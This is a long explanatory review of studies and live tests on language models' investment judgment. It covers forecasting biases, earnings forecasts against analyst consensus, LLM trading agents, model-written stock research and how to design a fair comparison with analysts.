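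Telling GPT-4o to avoid human biases hardly helped when it forecast the whole market. A prompt that described the research on extrapolation reduced the weight it gave to the latest month by about a third. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's market forecasts were similar to GPT-4o's, with correlations of 0.74 and 0.67. This similarity is better evidence of a shared habit than Zhang's near-identical calls, because these forecasts varied from month to month.

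In *Your AI, Not Your View*, by contrast, models given written arguments more often favored the view that a trend would reverse than the view that it would continue. This preference was statistically significant for four models, including GPT-4.1. The two studies used different models, but they suggest that the investment style a model favors when given written arguments may not match the one it follows when given numbers.

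### Ranges that are too narrow

Chen and colleagues also gave GPT-4o up to ten years of a stock's monthly returns and asked it to forecast the next month's return. They also asked for a low estimate that the actual return should have a 10% chance of falling below, and a high estimate that it should have a 10% chance of exceeding. The actual return should fall between the two estimates 80% of the time, but it did so in only 69.3% of 485 cases. A range from the 10th to the 90th percentile of the returns in the prompt, which GPT-4o had the data to compute, would have contained the actual return 78.0% of the time. GPT-4o's forecasts were also too optimistic, averaging 2.0% a month compared with 1.38% in the data.

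Chief financial officers did far worse in an earlier survey, where their 80% confidence ranges contained the actual result only 36% of the time. However, they were forecasting the whole stock market, and other research has found that people do better when they see past returns.

### Eleven biases in 48 models

Keshavarz, Seagraves and Sirmans (2026) ran the broadest study of investor biases in models, testing 48 models for 11 biases. LeCompte's *AIs Only Human?* reports that they used 25 pairs of prompts for each bias. One prompt in each pair was neutral and the other was written to trigger the bias. Schmitt's *Testing how AI makes investment-related decisions* (2026) gives the example of a bond described as having either a 90% chance of keeping its investment-grade rating, which marks a fairly safe borrower, or a 10% chance of losing it. The two descriptions mean the same thing, but the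 models recommended the bond more often when they were given the first. Their valuations of a stock also shifted when the prompt mentioned that the stock had traded at $50 a year earlier.

Newer models were less prone to both errors but more averse to losses. It is a mistake to value a bond differently because its description has been reworded with the same meaning. Loss aversion is harder to call a mistake, because an investor may reasonably care more about avoiding a loss than about making an equal gain. But if the client hasn't expressed that preference, a model that recommends the cautious choice is applying its own loss aversion.

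## Live tests of earnings forecasts and trading

Recording a model's forecasts before companies report rules out look-ahead bias without hiding names or dates. It also stops the tester from trying ten prompts on past data and publishing the best one. But good results could still come from luck or from a choice of companies that happens to suit the forecaster. The benchmark may also be too easy to beat, which is a major concern for the best-known live test of earnings forecasts.

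### Samaya against the consensus

In October 2026, the startup Samaya, which sells AI research software to banks and hedge funds, told Fortune magazine that it could predict earnings more accurately than analysts. Roberts (2026), in *I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street*, describes the test that followed. Fortune and Samaya chose 50 companies from ten sectors, all due to report between October 26 and November 5. At least a day before each report, Samaya forecast the company's revenue or its EPS, whichever mattered more for that company. Its forecast was closer than Bloomberg's consensus for 40 of the 50.

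Roberts gives full figures for five companies:

| Company and measure | Consensus | Samaya | Actual | Closer forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon, revenue | $34.77 billion | $34.52 billion | $34.31 billion | Samaya |
| Palantir, revenue | $2.18 billion | $2.30 billion | $2.31 billion | Samaya |
| UPS, adjusted EPS | $1.62 | $1.65 | $1.67 | Samaya |
| Permian Resources, EPS | $0.625 | $0.69 | $0.69 | Samaya |
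| Yum Brands, EPS | $1.49 | $1.42 | $1.56 | Consensus |

Analysts also came closer on S&P Global, PayPal, Amazon and Google. Samaya's chief executive, Maithra Raghu, said its system typically lost to analysts on very big companies, about which analysts publish a lot of private research. Samaya had trained the system mostly on public material such as filings, news reports and interview transcripts. Her explanation is plausible, but she offered it after seeing the results, and it rests on only ten losses.

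If each comparison were a fair coin toss, the chance of 40 or more wins would be

(number of ways to win 40, 41, … or 50 times) ÷ 2⁵⁰ ≈ 13.4 billion ÷ 1.13 million billion

or about 1.2 in 100,000. Publicity can't explain the result either. If twenty startups with no skill had each run this test and only the luckiest had told a magazine, it would typically have won about 32 times.

The calculation assumes that the 50 comparisons were independent, but all the companies reported within two weeks in the same economy. If business was generally better than analysts expected, a forecaster who tended to forecast slightly above the consensus would win many of the comparisons for the same reason. If the results for any two companies had a correlation of 0.1, the 50 comparisons would contain about as much information as 8 or 9 independent ones, and the chance of winning 80% of them by luck would rise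 to about 4%. Samaya's result would still be encouraging, but a second season would add much more evidence than another 50 companies from the first.

### Adding the usual surprise

A coin toss is also too weak a baseline, because the consensus errs in a predictable direction, usually too low. Roberts (2026), in *Why companies' earnings always seem to 'beat' consensus estimates*, retells a story from a 1997 Fortune article that shows how companies encourage this. After Bill Gates and Steve Ballmer gave analysts a grim account of Microsoft's prospects, one analyst congratulated them on scaring everybody, and the two gave each other a high five. Herding makes the error harder to correct. The head of research at Zacks, a firm that compiles consensus figures, told Roberts that analysts who feel strongly about a company's quarter typically still move their estimates closer to everyone else's.

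A simple baseline can exploit this by taking the consensus and adding a little. The adjusted forecast is closer than the consensus whenever

actual result > consensus + ½ × amount added

Adding a very small amount to the consensus therefore wins almost every time a company beats it. The table shows how often S&P 500 companies beat the consensus. The averages come from FactSet for EPS and Estrada (2026) for revenue. The second-quarter figures come from FactSet's *Earnings Insight* (2026), and the last row comes from EconoTimes' *S&P 500 EPS Beats Outnumber Revenue Beats as Earnings Upside Stays Modest* (2026).

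| Period | Beat consensus on EPS | Beat consensus on revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year average | 76% | 67% |
| Five-year average | 78% | 70% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 87% | 77% |
| Third quarter of 2026, reports up to October 23 | 83% | 66% |

With 84% of companies beating the consensus on EPS by mid-November, adding a tenth of a cent to every consensus forecast would have won about 42 of 50 comparisons. With 66% beating it on revenue, a similarly tiny addition would have won 33. Roberts doesn't say how many of Samaya's forecasts were for each measure. If they were evenly split, this rule would have been expected to win 37 or 38. It would have won at least 40 about one time in four, if we ignore that the results all came from the same earnings season. Someone with no knowledge of the companies could therefore have hoped to roughly match Samaya's 40 wins.

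The rule wins so often because counting wins ignores how much closer a forecast is. Adding a tenth of a cent does not usefully improve an estimate of UPS's earnings. Adding the average surprise is a more useful baseline, but the size of the surprise varies much more than its direction. According to FactSet, earnings exceeded the consensus by an average of 7.0% over five years, measured across all companies together. With most second-quarter results for 2026 in, the figure was 29.2%. A quarter later, MarketWatch put it at 2.7%. Adding 7.0% wins only if the surprise is larger than 3.5%, so this baseline probably lost many comparisons that autumn.

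For the three EPS forecasts in Samaya's table, the adjusted consensus would have been $1.73 for UPS, $0.67 for Permian and $1.59 for Yum. It is less accurate than the plain consensus on UPS and more accurate on the other two. Its average error is 4.0 cents, against 5.3 for Samaya and 6.2 for the plain consensus. Most of Samaya's error comes from Yum, and a journalist chose these three examples because they were interesting, so they don't represent the other 47. But they show that a system can beat analysts and still be less accurate than a simple correction of their forecasts.

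There are signs that Samaya did more than simply forecast above the consensus. Its forecast for Verizon's revenue was below the consensus, and the actual figure was lower still, so any upward adjustment would have made the consensus less accurate. Samaya was also almost exactly right on Palantir, and Roberts reports that most of its wins were by a considerable margin. The 50 rows of Fortune's spreadsheet could be used to compare the average errors of Samaya, the consensus and the adjusted consensus, which would show whether Samaya's forecasts were better than the simple rule. Its record on companies that fell short of the consensus would be even more informative, because a tendency to forecast high can't help there.

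### What the result says about judgment

AI models may be less resistant to peer pressure and gloomy briefings from executives than Roberts argues. News reports and interviews carry the same gloomy guidance, and the models in *Fin-Bias* often adopted an analyst's rating even when it contradicted the rest of the report. Raghu herself worries that training on analysts' notes, which Samaya is likely to do, could make the system favor consensus, as analysts do.

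Samaya is also a specialised system, so its success is not direct evidence of how well a general-purpose model exercises judgment on its own. The company's website describes agents that combine a client's own research with filings, transcripts and licensed data. Samaya AI (2026) announced in July that its system had outperformed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on FrontierFinance, a benchmark of investment work that Samaya itself published. If the system is better than those models, some of its success in forecasting earnings is due to what Samaya added. Testing a general-purpose model without those additions on the same 50 companies would have shown how much they contributed.

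A smaller but avoidable concern is that Samaya helped choose the companies and measures. A forecaster in that position could favor companies whose public data are unusually informative, or avoid the harder of the two measures. Roberts reports no sign that Samaya did this. Timing may also have helped Samaya. The rules allowed a forecast a day before the results, when a company's competitors might already have reported, while a consensus can include estimates that analysts made weeks earlier.

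An accurate earnings forecast is also not enough to justify a stock recommendation, since share prices already allow for a typical beat. MarketWatch reports that companies missing the consensus that season fell by an average of only 1.1% from two days before the results to two days after, compared with 3.1% over the previous five years. A short seller who foresaw every miss would have earned about 1% a trade before costs. The forecasts in the test were also made less than a quarter ahead, for a period that had already ended. Much of the work in such a forecast is estimating what has already happened, whereas a twelve-month recommendation depends on what the company and its competitors do next.

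### Two fleets of trading agents

Trading tests also require the agent to act on its view, and market results determine its score. The largest live record comes from DX Research Group, a laboratory that builds trading agents for cryptocurrency markets. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes two fleets of agents. The record spans about six months, but the fleets traded on only 90 days of it.

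The first fleet of agents ran for 21 days from late February. Users put real money into 3,505 accounts, and in each one a copy of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B traded twelve memecoins, which are cryptocurrencies with no business behind them. Only 16.2% of the accounts finished with a profit. Each trade cost 2.3% in fees, enough to make almost any active trader lose money. The agents also often bought the same coins. Within one hour on March 1, for example, 1,544 of them bought the same coin, which isn't surprising since they all used the same model.

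The second fleet started in June and had about 100 agents active at a time, nearly all using the newer Qwen3.7-plus. They traded perpetual futures, contracts that let a trader bet on a price with borrowed money and that never expire. Most accounts were paper accounts, meaning that the prices were live but the money was imaginary. Barton and colleagues compared the agents with human retail traders on the same exchange, in the days up to August 15:

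| | Agents | Retail traders |
|---|---|---|
| Trades closed at a profit, over four days | 41% | 50% |
| Accounts in profit, over a week | 15% | 53% |
| Median time a trade stayed open | 2.05 hours | 2.18 hours |
| Trades betting on a rising price | about 78% | about 60% |

The agents did badly, but the comparison is weaker than a six-month record suggests, because the win rates cover only four days and 353 trades by agents. The researchers warn that trades on the same day share the same market, so treating them as independent makes the margin of error about 2.5 times too small. With that correction, the nine-point gap is about 1.4 standard errors. They say their headline results survive an adjustment for shared days, but four days provide little data for that adjustment. The retail traders also came from a leaderboard, which may over-represent successful ones. In addition, the agents' stronger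 preference for rising prices would have hurt them in any week when prices fell.

The losses over a longer period are better evidence. From June 8 to July 26, the fleet lost $217,000, mostly in simulated accounts, and would have lost $148,000 without fees. The simulated accounts also ignored some costs that real traders pay, so the agents' true performance was probably worse.

### Who made the decisions

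The agents' settings determined much of their behavior. Users chose a risk level from 1 to 5, which largely determined how much an agent borrowed. The agents' screen listed the three coins with the largest gains, and agents picked the third-ranked coin 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which was not shown. Coins ranked third and fourth were otherwise alike, so the difference came from the display, which would have had little influence on an agent that weighed the evidence.

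The agents also failed to adjust to risk. Barton and colleagues sorted 6,400 closed trades into six groups by how much the price had been moving. Prices in the most volatile group moved nearly six times as much as in the calmest, yet typical borrowing was five times the trader's own stake in every group. Users' settings explain part of this too, but an agent that follows a fixed setting in all conditions isn't exercising judgment about risk.

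In another trial, the agents had to calculate how far the price could move before the exchange closed the trade and took their stake. They wrote down the figure 45% of the time and traded as much as before. The trades for which they wrote it down ended in forced closure more often than the others (5.8% against 1.2%), probably because the agents did the calculation when they were planning aggressive trades. In Liu and Liu's experiment, by contrast, restating a risk strongly affected the model's recommendation. The results may differ because the danger in this trial came from the amount of borrowing, which was determined mostly by a setting that the model's reasoning hardly affected.

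Automatically closing every trade at a 2% loss or a 4% gain would have helped more. It would have added an average of 0.39 percentage points per trade, though the fleet would still have lost money. About 43% of the trades were ahead by 3% or more at some point within a day, and nearly half of those still closed at a loss.

A stronger model did not make measurably better choices. The researchers saved 416 situations from live trading and replayed them with Claude Fable 5 and two Qwen3.7 models. They scored each choice by how far it fell short of the best result available, and all three models had an average shortfall between 2.63 and 2.64 percentage points. When given the same situation again, Claude changed its choice in 35% of cases, while the Qwen models changed theirs in 90% to 95%. Claude cost $203.61 to run, compared with $8.25 for Qwen3.7-plus.

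This tie is weak evidence about which model would make the better analyst. Trades lasting a couple of hours give a model almost nothing to analyze, and if nobody can predict the next few hours, good and bad analysts will score the same. Positions held for more than a day had a median gain of 0.23%, compared with a loss of 0.15% for those held under an hour. But trades that go wrong quickly tend to be closed quickly, so longer-held positions would look better even if the agents were no more skilled at longer horizons.

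### From backtests to real money

Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Make Money in Crypto?*, tested trading methods in a backtest, then in a paper account, and then with real money. The backtest covered 2025 and began with 32 methods, including language models, agents built on them, and older machine-learning programs that learn from price data. Fourteen methods went on to paper trading, which ran from June 4 to September 21, 2026. Their backtest results were a poor guide to how they did on paper. Eight of the 14 were older programs that had made money in the backtest, and only two of those made money on paper. The other six methods had all lost money in the backtest, and all six made money on paper.

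Four methods traded with real money from August 24 to September 21. The researchers also ran a backtest and a paper account for the same four weeks, so the market was identical in each column of this table of returns:

| Method | Backtest | Paper account | Real money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, a language model | +6.18% | +10.10% | +3.72% |
| LSTM, an older program | −2.25% | −0.48% | −0.33% |
| XGBoost, an older program | −3.60% | +0.34% | −0.79% |
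| TRA, an older program | −9.21% | −10.82% | −14.74% |
| Holding Bitcoin | +11.63% | +11.63% | +11.63% |

None of the four methods beat holding Bitcoin. Qwen, the only language model among them, made 6.38 points less with real money than on paper. Yu and colleagues consider execution a plausible cause, because the average gap between the intended and actual price across the four methods was nearly six times as large with real money. Qwen also took about two and a half minutes to carry out a decision, while the older programs took 10 to 14 seconds. A language model can also make different choices each time it runs, so part of Qwen's shortfall may have nothing to do with the exchange.

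Selection may explain some of the disappointing live results. Yu and colleagues promoted the four methods with the highest paper-trading alpha as of August 23 to the live test. The best of 14 records usually owes something to luck, which doesn't carry over to the next month. Over the full paper-trading test, Qwen returned 37.8%, ahead of Bitcoin's 30.4%, but the live test covered four weeks in which Qwen lagged.

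Four weeks is also too short to show that Qwen lacks skill. Bitcoin was so volatile during the live test that a swing of about 11 percentage points in four weeks would be ordinary, so Qwen's 8-point shortfall could easily be chance. The study is much stronger evidence about backtests than about judgment. Bitcoin has no earnings, managers or competitors' accounts to study, so little of what an analyst knows about companies would help anyone trade it.

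### Trading contests

Public contests between models have attracted more attention than either study. The most visible is Alpha Arena, run by the company nof1, in which six models each traded $10,000 of real money on the same exchange as the second fleet. Barton and colleagues point out that it publishes profits and losses but not the records needed to trace how settings and software affected the trades. Using real money makes the results hard to fake but no easier to interpret. One of the six would finish first even if they all traded at random, and last season's winner would then have a one-in-six chance of winning again.

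A contest's ranking can also depend heavily on the day it ends. *LiveMACE* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gave five models simulated accounts to trade American stocks and cryptocurrencies from April 13 to May 13, 2026. In each of four versions of the test, which gave the models different tools or rules, pairs of models swapped places in the ranking by return between 19 and 29 times. In one version, DeepSeek-V3.2 returned 5.765% and GPT-5.4 returned 5.738%, a gap of $2.70 on a $10,000 account.

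Zhao and colleagues also scored how the agents worked, for example whether they chose useful tools and obeyed trading rules. Rankings based on these scores were far steadier, with no more than eight swaps in any version, but they didn't match the returns. In the version that tested tool use, Grok-4.20 had the highest return but the lowest score for using tools. Either returns that month depended on something other than careful work, or the scores failed to measure the work that mattered. Another language model assigned some of the scores, and nobody has shown that agents with high scores invest better over a year.

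Analysts' target prices look a year ahead, and all of these contests are much shorter. A tester has to wait until late 2027 to score even one twelve-month forecast from each of today's models, and by then their makers will probably have replaced them.

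## What professional analysts find in model-written research

An experienced analyst can check the figures and reasoning in a model's report on the day it appears, without waiting a year to see how the share price moves. The most detailed test of this kind comes from Spain's securities regulator, the CNMV. In *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026) had four AI systems pick Spanish stocks for ten months, recorded the mistakes in the systems' reasoning, and measured whether the picks improved when a person corrected those mistakes.

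### Three ways of asking for a stock pick

At the start of each month from April 2025 to January 2026, the researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity to score the 35 companies in the IBEX 35, Spain's main share index. A score near 1 meant that the system expected the stock to beat the index that month, and a score near 0 that it expected the stock to trail. The systems could search the web, and the researchers always used the current version. (Perplexity is a search service that passes questions to different models without disclosing which one answered.) There were three procedures:

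1. Simple prompt: the system chose its own method.
2. Formula: the prompt listed twelve measures and the weight of each, such as 12% for the price-to-earnings ratio (share price divided by EPS) and 9% for recent price momentum.
3. Supervision: a person reviewed each score from the formula prompt and had the system correct bad arithmetic, old data and misread ratios.

The paper calls the third procedure "chain-of-thought reasoning", which normally involves no supervisor, so a hasty reader could credit the model with the supervisor's work.

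### Errors behind fluent answers

Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk sorted the mistakes into 22 types in four groups. The table gives two examples from each group.

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Finding data | Used the accounts of Amadeus Fire, a German staffing company, for the Spanish travel technology company Amadeus IT; combined 2025 earnings with a 2024 share price |
| Interpreting it | Treated a low price-to-earnings ratio as a bad sign; added debt in dollars to market value in euros |
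| Calculating | Gave a weighted score of 0.71 when the correct result was 0.56; replaced missing earnings with zero |
| Checking and explaining | Acknowledged a wrong return on equity and kept using it; gave every bank the same default score of 0.85 |

One such error can change a recommendation. Suppose a cheap stock deserves 0.9 on the price-to-earnings measure, but the system reverses the scale and gives it 0.1. If the measure has a weight of 12%, the stock's total score falls by about 0.10, which could easily drop it from the buy list. The accompanying text would read just as well, which is why the researchers warn of a "fluency trap".

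Some of the errors are debatable. A low price-to-earnings ratio can mean that investors expect profits to fall, and the published formula prompt didn't specify whether a high or low ratio was better. The researchers also counted it as an error when a system cut a score from 0.58 to 0.55 for "uncertainty", although analysts routinely make such adjustments. They published no error rates and mentioned no second reviewer, so readers can't tell how often the systems failed. Newer versions made fewer mistakes, but all four groups of errors still appeared in January 2026.

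### What the formula and the supervisor added

Each month, the researchers simulated buying the five stocks with the highest scores and selling short the five with the lowest. The table shows the average monthly return above that of the index.

| System | Simple prompt | Formula | Formula and supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | −0.7% | 1.5% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek | 0.7% | 2.4% | 2.7% |
| Gemini | 0.9% | 2.8% | 3.0% |
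| Perplexity | 0.5% | 2.3% | 3.5% |
| Average | 0.4% | 2.2% | 3.0% |

The simple prompt comes closest to testing the systems' own judgment, and its result is indistinguishable from zero. The supervised version's average return was 2.7 percentage points a month higher. About 1.9 points of that came with the formula and 0.8 with the corrections, so most of the gain came from rules that people had written.

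Only 18% of the score calls for a language model: 12% is news sentiment and 6% is the outlook for the industry. The other 82% comes from figures that someone could look up and put in a spreadsheet. The better the supervisor did the job, the closer the result came to a correct calculation of the formula, and the less it depended on which model had produced the first draft. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk did not test the formula without a model, a comparison that would have shown what the models contributed.

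The supervisor's contribution is also uncertain. Supervision added only 0.2 points to the monthly average for Gemini and 0.3 for DeepSeek, while the published results imply a standard error of 1.0 to 2.2 points for each system's average. Across all 35 stocks, supervision lowered the share of correct predictions from 57.9% to 57.1%. The simple prompt got 55.4%. With 350 predictions per system, differences that small could easily be chance.

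Timing may have favored the supervised version. The systems answered the first two prompts on the first trading day of the month, but the reviews sometimes took longer. The researchers restricted the data to the previous month, yet a reviewer correcting scores a few days later could have known which shares had started to rise. Even an honest reviewer might look harder for errors in a score that those price moves seemed to contradict.

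The returns call for the same caution as those in the trading tests. The researchers did not separate stock selection from market and style exposure, and they report no deduction for trading costs. Spanish bank shares rose steeply during those months, so giving every bank the default score of 0.85 could have made money.

### Adding official filings

In another version, the researchers uploaded each company's CNMV filings from the previous month and averaged the resulting score with the earlier one. Only the other three systems took part, because Gemini's free version could not read attachments when the test began.

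According to the paper, filings made the forecasts more accurate. With the simple prompt, the share of correct predictions rose from 55.4% to 57.9%, although only the first figure includes Gemini. For the three systems that read filings, the average monthly excess return rose from 0.2% to 1.0% with the simple prompt, but fell from 2.1% to 1.7% with the formula and from 3.1% to 2.0% with supervision.

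DeepSeek caused much of the decline, because it often failed to process long filings completely. With DeepSeek excluded, filings raised the formula's return from 1.9% to 2.7%, but the supervised return still fell, from about 3.3% to 2.9%. Official documents may help most when a system would otherwise rely on whatever it finds on the web, but ten months of returns are too few to establish this.

### Experts as graders

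CFA Institute's *Outperformed by AI* (June 2025), by the portfolio manager Michael Schopf, describes a test in which experts compared models' reports directly with analysts' work. Schopf and his colleagues had six models analyze the strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats (SWOT) of Deutsche Telekom, the Japanese drug maker Daiichi Sankyo and the American barge operator Kirby. Each was the stock that analysts rated most highly in its region, and Schopf wanted to know whether models would find weaknesses that the analysts had overlooked.

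With detailed prompts, some models wrote deeper and more specific analyses than the analysts did, and they often listed risks the analysts had missed. Google's Gemini Advanced 2.5, in Deep Research mode, ranked first, followed by OpenAI's o1 Pro. ChatGPT 4o ranked last. The best models took 10 to 15 minutes per analysis, and the simpler ones took less than a minute. Better prompting improved performance by up to 40%.

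That 40% is a gain on a grading scale with six criteria: structure, plausibility, specificity, depth, cross-checking and "meta-evaluation". Schopf's article does not say who graded the analyses or whether the graders knew which ones came from models. Polish could raise the score, because a long, orderly, detailed text will do well on structure, specificity and depth, and a false claim can still be plausible. None of the criteria measures whether a risk later hurt the company or how much it should have lowered the shares' value.

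The choice of companies also helped the models. Analysts who recommend a stock have little reason to write at length about its weaknesses, while a model told to list weaknesses will produce some for any company. Giving the models the least popular stocks as well would show whether their lists differ between good and bad businesses. A SWOT analysis also contains no estimate or choice, so even an excellent one isn't investment judgment as defined here.

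The brokerage Bernstein did ask AI tools for commitments. Its head of India research, Venugopal Garre, led a test of more than ten tools, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and several built for finance, according to the Financial Times article *AI can’t write good analyst research yet, says analyst*. The tools were good at finding public data and drawing charts. They also mostly did well at listing investors' concerns from three years of earnings-call transcripts and rating how management had dealt with them.

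Two other tasks went badly. In one, the tools had to write a first report on a company, with a rating, EPS forecasts, a target price and the calculation behind it. In the other, they received ten years of accounts and had to build a financial model, a spreadsheet in which an analyst can change assumptions such as sales growth and see the effect on future earnings. Even after repeated and refined prompts, the tools returned false information and spreadsheets full of errors. Most could not build a financial model, and Garre found little predictive power in the ones that worked. The tools also could not properly assess management decisions such as a joint venture with a Chinese company, where politics matters as much as the accounts.

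Bernstein's own analysts graded these results, knowing that the work came from AI. They scored the tools partly on how humanlike they were, which is a doubtful standard because a forecast can differ from an analyst's and still be right. The article reports no scores for analysts doing the same tasks, so we can't tell whether they would have beaten the tools' poor average. These problems matter less for spreadsheets that didn't work, since any grader should fail them.

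That failure is probably out of date. CFA Institute's *Where AI Ends and Investment Judgment Begins* (2026) reports that by February 2026 AI could pass all three levels of the exam for the CFA, a leading qualification for investment analysts, and complete long analysis tasks on its own. Garre's complaint about joint ventures may be less dated, since it concerns weighing evidence rather than producing a file without errors.

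Both sets of testers had a stake in the result. Schopf advises investment firms on combining people with AI, and he concluded that the combination will beat either alone. Bernstein's analysts do the work that the tools would replace, and they concluded that the tools can't do it. This doesn't make either conclusion wrong, but graders who don't know whether a person or a model wrote the research would be much more convincing.

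### A copy of last year's method

Financial firms can also give a model an analyst's past reports and have it write the next one. A July 2026 experiment in China did this with three agents, WorkBuddy, AlphaEngine and Tencent's IMA. The only available account is a short news summary from 中财网, *AI难复现分析师最新框架 人类判断仍是核心* (2026), whose title means roughly "AI struggles to reproduce an analyst's latest framework; human judgment remains central". The summary names neither the analyst nor the brokerage. Each agent extracted the analyst's method from the old reports and used it to write an outlook for stocks, bonds and other assets in the second half of 2026. The research team then compared the three outlooks with the analyst's published outlook.

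All three agents correctly identified the analyst's established framework, which starts from conditions in money and credit. But the analyst had moved on to one that combined a six-stage model of the business cycle with popular investment themes and a measure of how crowded trades had become. The agents had reproduced an average of the analyst's past thinking. In its report, the brokerage rated the agents highly on retrieving data, restating frameworks and listing risks, and poorly on judging current conditions, departing from consensus and checking data quality.

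How much this counts against the agents depends on what the old reports contained. If the most recent ones already used the new framework, the agents gave too much weight to the older ones. If none did, the agents could not have known about the change, and a junior colleague with the same reports would probably have missed it too. The agents were also asked to copy a method, so the test shows little about whether they could have improved it.

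Matching the analyst also doesn't make an agent right. *Fin-Bias* faulted models for adopting an analyst's view too readily, whereas here the team marked agents down for failing to anticipate one. If money and credit prove the better guide to the second half of 2026, the agents' outlooks will have been more useful than the analyst's. One analyst and one outlook are too few to show a general weakness, but the experiment does identify a practical risk that a firm building an agent from its best analyst's archive may get a good imitation of views the analyst no longer holds.

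### Analysts after FactSet added AI

Most analysts use AI to help with research that they still write and sign themselves. On December 14, 2023, FactSet launched Mercury, an AI assistant that answers questions using the company's financial data and makes charts and presentations. In *Generative AI for Analysts*, Xue, Zhang and Zhu (2025) treated the launch as a natural experiment and examined reports by 413 teams of analysts from January 2022 to October 2024. Their final sample had 46,853 observations, each covering one company in one report.

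They could not see who used Mercury, so they looked for reports that cited FactSet as a source. They then compared how these reports and others changed after the launch:

effect = (FactSet reports after − before) − (other reports after − before)

A change such as the spread of ChatGPT cancels out if it affected both groups of analysts equally. The calculation also adjusted for the date, the analyst, and changes at each company and brokerage.

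The number of distinct sources in FactSet reports rose by 26%, topics by 24% and analytical methods by 21%, as counted by GPT-4o-mini. Analysts were also more likely to publish within three days of an earnings announcement. Reports that cited Bloomberg or other data services showed no similar change, which makes an industry-wide trend a less likely explanation.

Their forecasts, however, became less accurate relative to those of other analysts. Xue and colleagues measured this as

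relative accuracy = (median error of recent forecasts − this analyst's error) ÷ standard deviation of recent errors

For example, suppose recent forecasts for a company have a median error of 10 cents and a standard deviation of 4 cents. An analyst whose error is 8 cents scores 0.5. The study found an average drop of 0.157, which here would increase the analyst's error by about 0.6 cents. That increase is small for one forecast but noticeable across thousands. FactSet reports also led to less extra trading in the companies' shares, by 21% of the average, so investors may have found them less informative.

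The current figures, from September 2026, are more modest than those in an earlier version of the paper, in which Xue and colleagues reported gains of 40% in sources, 34% in topics and 25% in methods, and a 59% rise in forecast errors. The newer estimate for forecast errors, which is on a different scale, is the one to quote instead of the 59%.

### Too much to weigh

The loss of accuracy was concentrated among busy analysts, meaning those who followed many companies, worked in small teams or revised forecasts for several companies on the same day. The loss was weak or absent among other analysts. After the launch, FactSet reports also contained a more conflicting mix of good and bad signals, and reports with more conflict tended to have less accurate forecasts. Xue and colleagues conclude that the tool gave analysts more evidence than the busiest of them had time to check and combine.

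To test this, they trained a random forest, a statistical program that averages many simple decision rules, to forecast earnings from company accounts, recent consensus forecasts and signals in the reports. Its accuracy did not fall for FactSet reports after the launch, even where the analysts were busy. This suggests that the evidence in the reports had not become worse and that analysts were making poorer use of it. The program also made slightly smaller errors than the analysts overall, but this result is weaker because its training data included companies' results from the years it was forecasting.

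The study has other limits. An analyst can cite FactSet without using Mercury, and an analyst who cites another service may be using ChatGPT. The share of reports citing FactSet also doubled, from about 25% to 50%, so the reports before and after the launch may differ in ways the adjustments missed. The main results include a check that the two groups' content was not already diverging before the launch, but no such check for accuracy. The sample ends in October 2024, when these tools were far less capable than they are now.

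Klement's *The upside of AI for investment analysis* presents the same study only as good news, concluding that AI improves investment analysis because reports were faster to produce, broader and more sophisticated. The article leaves out the forecasts. A reader replied that counts of sources and topics rise automatically when text takes less effort to produce, and the accuracy result supports that objection.

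Other research finds that AI makes analysts more accurate. *AI-powered Analysts* reports better earnings forecasts at brokerages that had integrated AI more fully, especially from analysts with less experience of the company they were covering. It attributes part of the gain to less fatigue and optimism. If both findings are right, AI relieved tired analysts at those brokerages but overloaded busy ones who used FactSet. Xue and colleagues suggest that such findings conflict because general tools like ChatGPT save time on routine work, while Mercury gives analysts more material to consider. Analysts themselves seem doubtful. In a survey that the paper cites, only 9% said that AI made their forecasts more accurate, and 55% had concerns about its accuracy or bias.

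Combining a person with a model therefore doesn't guarantee better judgment. The Spanish supervisor had a fixed formula and could check most of the inputs against a source. FactSet's users had to decide how much each additional fact should change a forecast, which they couldn't look up and needed time to work out. A brokerage that used the hours saved by AI to assign each analyst more companies would recreate the conditions in which accuracy fell.

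## How to design a fair comparison with analysts

None of the tests described so far gave a current model and professional analysts the same documents at the same time and scored both on the same questions. Such a test would need four arms: the model alone, an analyst alone, an analyst working with the model, and simple baselines. It would ask only about future events, so the researchers would not have to hide company names. The main obstacle is size, because a test large enough to detect a realistic advantage in picking stocks could outlast several generations of models.

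### Companies, model and documents

The researchers first publish a dated plan that specifies the main comparison, the score that decides it and the number of forecasts. They then choose companies by a fixed rule, such as drawing 200 at random at the start of each quarter from the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium and small American companies. Every company drawn stays in the results, even if it later goes bankrupt.

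A careless rule for choosing stocks can let in information about the future. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trading system FinCon considered only stocks with more than 800 news articles across its training and test periods combined. Nobody could have known at the start of the test which stocks would reach that total.

Next, the researchers choose the model version, prompt and settings by testing them on companies outside the sample, then keep them fixed. Because a model's answers vary between runs, they run it three times per company and average the results. A fixed model will be out of date before a long test ends, so they could instead fix a rule for choosing the model, such as using whichever general-purpose model leads a named ranking on the first day of each quarter. The result would then apply to the practice of using the best available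 model, rather than to any single model.

For each company, the model and the analysts get the same packet two days after the company files its quarterly report. It contains that report, the latest annual report, the earnings-call transcript, two years of share prices and basic figures for competitors. It leaves out the consensus and analysts' ratings, which either side might copy. Everyone has 48 hours to answer and can't search the web. Analysts can spend up to four hours on each company. The researchers time-stamp and lock the answers before any outcome occurs.

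The analysts know the industry but don't currently follow the company, which removes some of their usual advantage. The consensus, recorded at the same deadline, is a baseline that still reflects what the company's regular analysts know. The consensus should exclude estimates made before the latest results. *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) matched timing similarly when comparing an older machine-learning program with analysts. It updated the program's company documents to just before each analyst's forecast.

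### The four arms

| Arm | What it does | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | Answers from the packet | Native judgment on the strong reading |
| Analyst alone | Answers from the packet without AI | Human judgment on the same evidence |
| Analyst with model | Uses the same packet and the same frozen model | What each adds to the other |
| Simple baselines | Apply fixed rules to public figures | How much of a good score needs no judgment |

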